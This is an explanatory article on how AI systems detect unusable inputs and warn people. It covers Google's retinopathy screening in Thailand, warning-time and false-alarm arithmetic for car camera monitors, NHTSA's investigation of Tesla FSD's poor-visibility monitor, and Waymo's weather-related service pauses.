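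Google responded by ending automatic referrals for patients whose images were rejected. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that eye specialists began to review those images alongside the patients' medical records instead. This can spare patients a journey without using the model to assess unusable images. Beede worked for Google, and she gives no figure for journeys avoided. She also reports that nurses could refer patients sooner when the system found disease.

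The rejection rate alone isn't enough to judge whether the threshold was too strict. We would also need to know how many of the rejected images the model would have misread, and how many of them specialists could read. A darker room might have prevented some of the rejections, because pupils open wider in the dark and let in more of the retinal camera's light.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a larger Thai study of 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening retinopathy. Screening led to 2,412 referrals (31.5% of patients) for unreadable images, signs of disease or poor eyesight combined, so the share due to the quality gate is unknown. Retina specialists checked every image as a safety measure, so the study shows that the model worked well with close supervision, which a clinic short of specialists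 may not be able to provide.

### Warning time in a car

A nurse can retake an unusable photograph, but a driver warned that the car's camera input is unusable may have only a few seconds to brake. At 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), a car travels 30 × 1.5 = 45 metres during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and another 30² / (2 × 7) ≈ 64 metres while braking at 7 metres per second squared, about 109 metres in total. The warning must therefore come at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle at that speed. If it comes 2 seconds before, the driver starts braking 15 metres from the obstacle and hits it at about 95 kilometres an hour.

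In dense fog, the driver and the camera may both be unable to see an obstacle 109 metres away, so the system has to warn about the fog itself before an obstacle becomes visible. At a visibility of 50 metres, the same driver would have to be travelling at about 65 kilometres an hour or less to stop in time.

Developers can lower a monitor's threshold so that it warns earlier, but this causes more false alarms. Suppose visibility is too poor in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and a monitor gives a warning in 95% of those minutes and in 1% of the others. In a million minutes, it gives 950 correct warnings and 9,990 false ones. About 91% of its warnings are therefore false, and drivers may learn to ignore them. Requiring the problem to last for a second before the monitor gives a warning would remove some false alarms, but a car moving at 30 metres per second would travel 30 metres in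 that time.

### The US investigation of Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. When Tesla began to phase out radar, it introduced a "degradation detection system", which is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and alert the driver.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) covered the broad question of whether FSD performs adequately in such conditions. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and focused it on the monitor and its warnings. NHTSA has to take this step before it can seek a recall, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail.

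NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the new stage, counts nine crashes, one of them fatal, and lists six more recent incidents for further analysis. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency found additional crashes in Tesla's responses and reports that FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

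Those are the agency's observations about individual crashes. It is still an allegation that, even after Tesla's update, the monitor generally fails to detect poor visibility or warn drivers properly. NHTSA says the data "raise concerns", and its later letter to Tesla refers to an "alleged defect". We also can't calculate a crash rate from nine crashes without knowing how far people drive with FSD in glare, fog or dust. The true number of crashes may be higher, because Tesla described limitations in its data and labels that prevented a consistent search for crashes, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

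Tesla concluded that an update to the monitor "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it, which suggests that it would have made no difference to the other six. Tesla began developing the update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened in November 2023. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

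In its closing document for the preliminary evaluation, NHTSA also notes that Tesla says "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation from glare. Using the sensor's raw readings could preserve detail that the image signal processor would discard, but it can't recover detail already lost to saturation or fog.

Outsiders can't check most of Tesla's evidence. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla argued that releasing its answers would reveal how FSD works in reduced visibility and help competitors. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) confirms that one later response has no public version.

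NHTSA's next letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026), contains 24 requests, several of them about warning time and false alarms. The agency asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view after the obstruction appears, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. It also asks for the monitor's thresholds, its numbers of correct and false detections, and whether changes meant to reduce false braking made the system miss more real hazards.

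In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers. A silent yellow alert makes false alarms less annoying, but a driver who is looking away can miss a real warning. NHTSA also asks about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of cameras. The title alone does not show that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

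The letter also asks Tesla whether its public statements are accurate. Tesla posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Elon Musk posted that it "can operate in all conditions". Drivers who believe these claims have less reason to take over in fog.

Low sun may also weaken driver monitoring. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that, according to Tesla's manual, the cabin camera's monitoring does not activate if sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Drivers are most likely to wear sunglasses in bright sun, when glare is also most likely to impair the road-facing cameras.

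Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on photon-counting, the details of each crash and the trade-offs of reducing false alarms (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). A Digital Trends timeline covering events up to mid-October 2026 lists no recall or decision in this investigation after the March upgrade.

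### Weather limits on robotaxis

A robotaxi has no driver to warn, so when conditions are too poor, the vehicle has to slow down, change its route or stop by itself, or the operator has to suspend the service.

Waymo's robotaxis have repeatedly driven into flooded roads. In May 2026 the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after some had done so in Texas. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026), it also tightened the weather limits for its vehicles and began work on further software safeguards. Waymo paused service that month in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. A software update did not end the problem. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo later had to pause service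 in Atlanta because a car had again driven into a flooded street.

An image-quality gate does little to detect floods, because an image of floodwater can be sharp and well exposed. A camera records the water's surface but not its depth, so water 5 centimetres deep can look the same as water 50 centimetres deep. Smooth water can also reflect laser pulses away from the car. Operators therefore need information from outside the vehicle, such as forecasts, flood warnings and reports from other cars.

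On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo suspended its service there at about 11 a.m. Some cars had already stopped in the water. Engadget describes one that stood in a flooded crosswalk while other drivers went around it, and another that stopped in the middle of a road and told its passenger to stay inside. Stopping kept these cars out of deeper water, but they were in the way of other traffic and could have delayed emergency vehicles.

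Five days later, Waymo suspended the service before the next storms arrived. The Los Angeles Times reports that the pause began at 4 a.m. on 23 November, after several days of talks with the city, and that Waymo gave no end date. The company planned to notify affected riders through its app and resume service gradually as the weather improved.

Suspending service early keeps cars from getting stranded, but it also leaves riders on dry streets without service, and some pauses will be unnecessary. If an operator suspends service whenever a reliable forecast gives a 30% chance of flooding, no flood will follow seven out of ten pauses. Waiting until the first street floods avoids those pauses, but some cars may already be stuck with passengers inside.

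Snow is another limit. Waymo launched in Denver in September 2026 but was still testing its vehicles in snow and winter conditions in late November. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's new Ojai taxis are meant to handle bad weather better, but it gives no test results.
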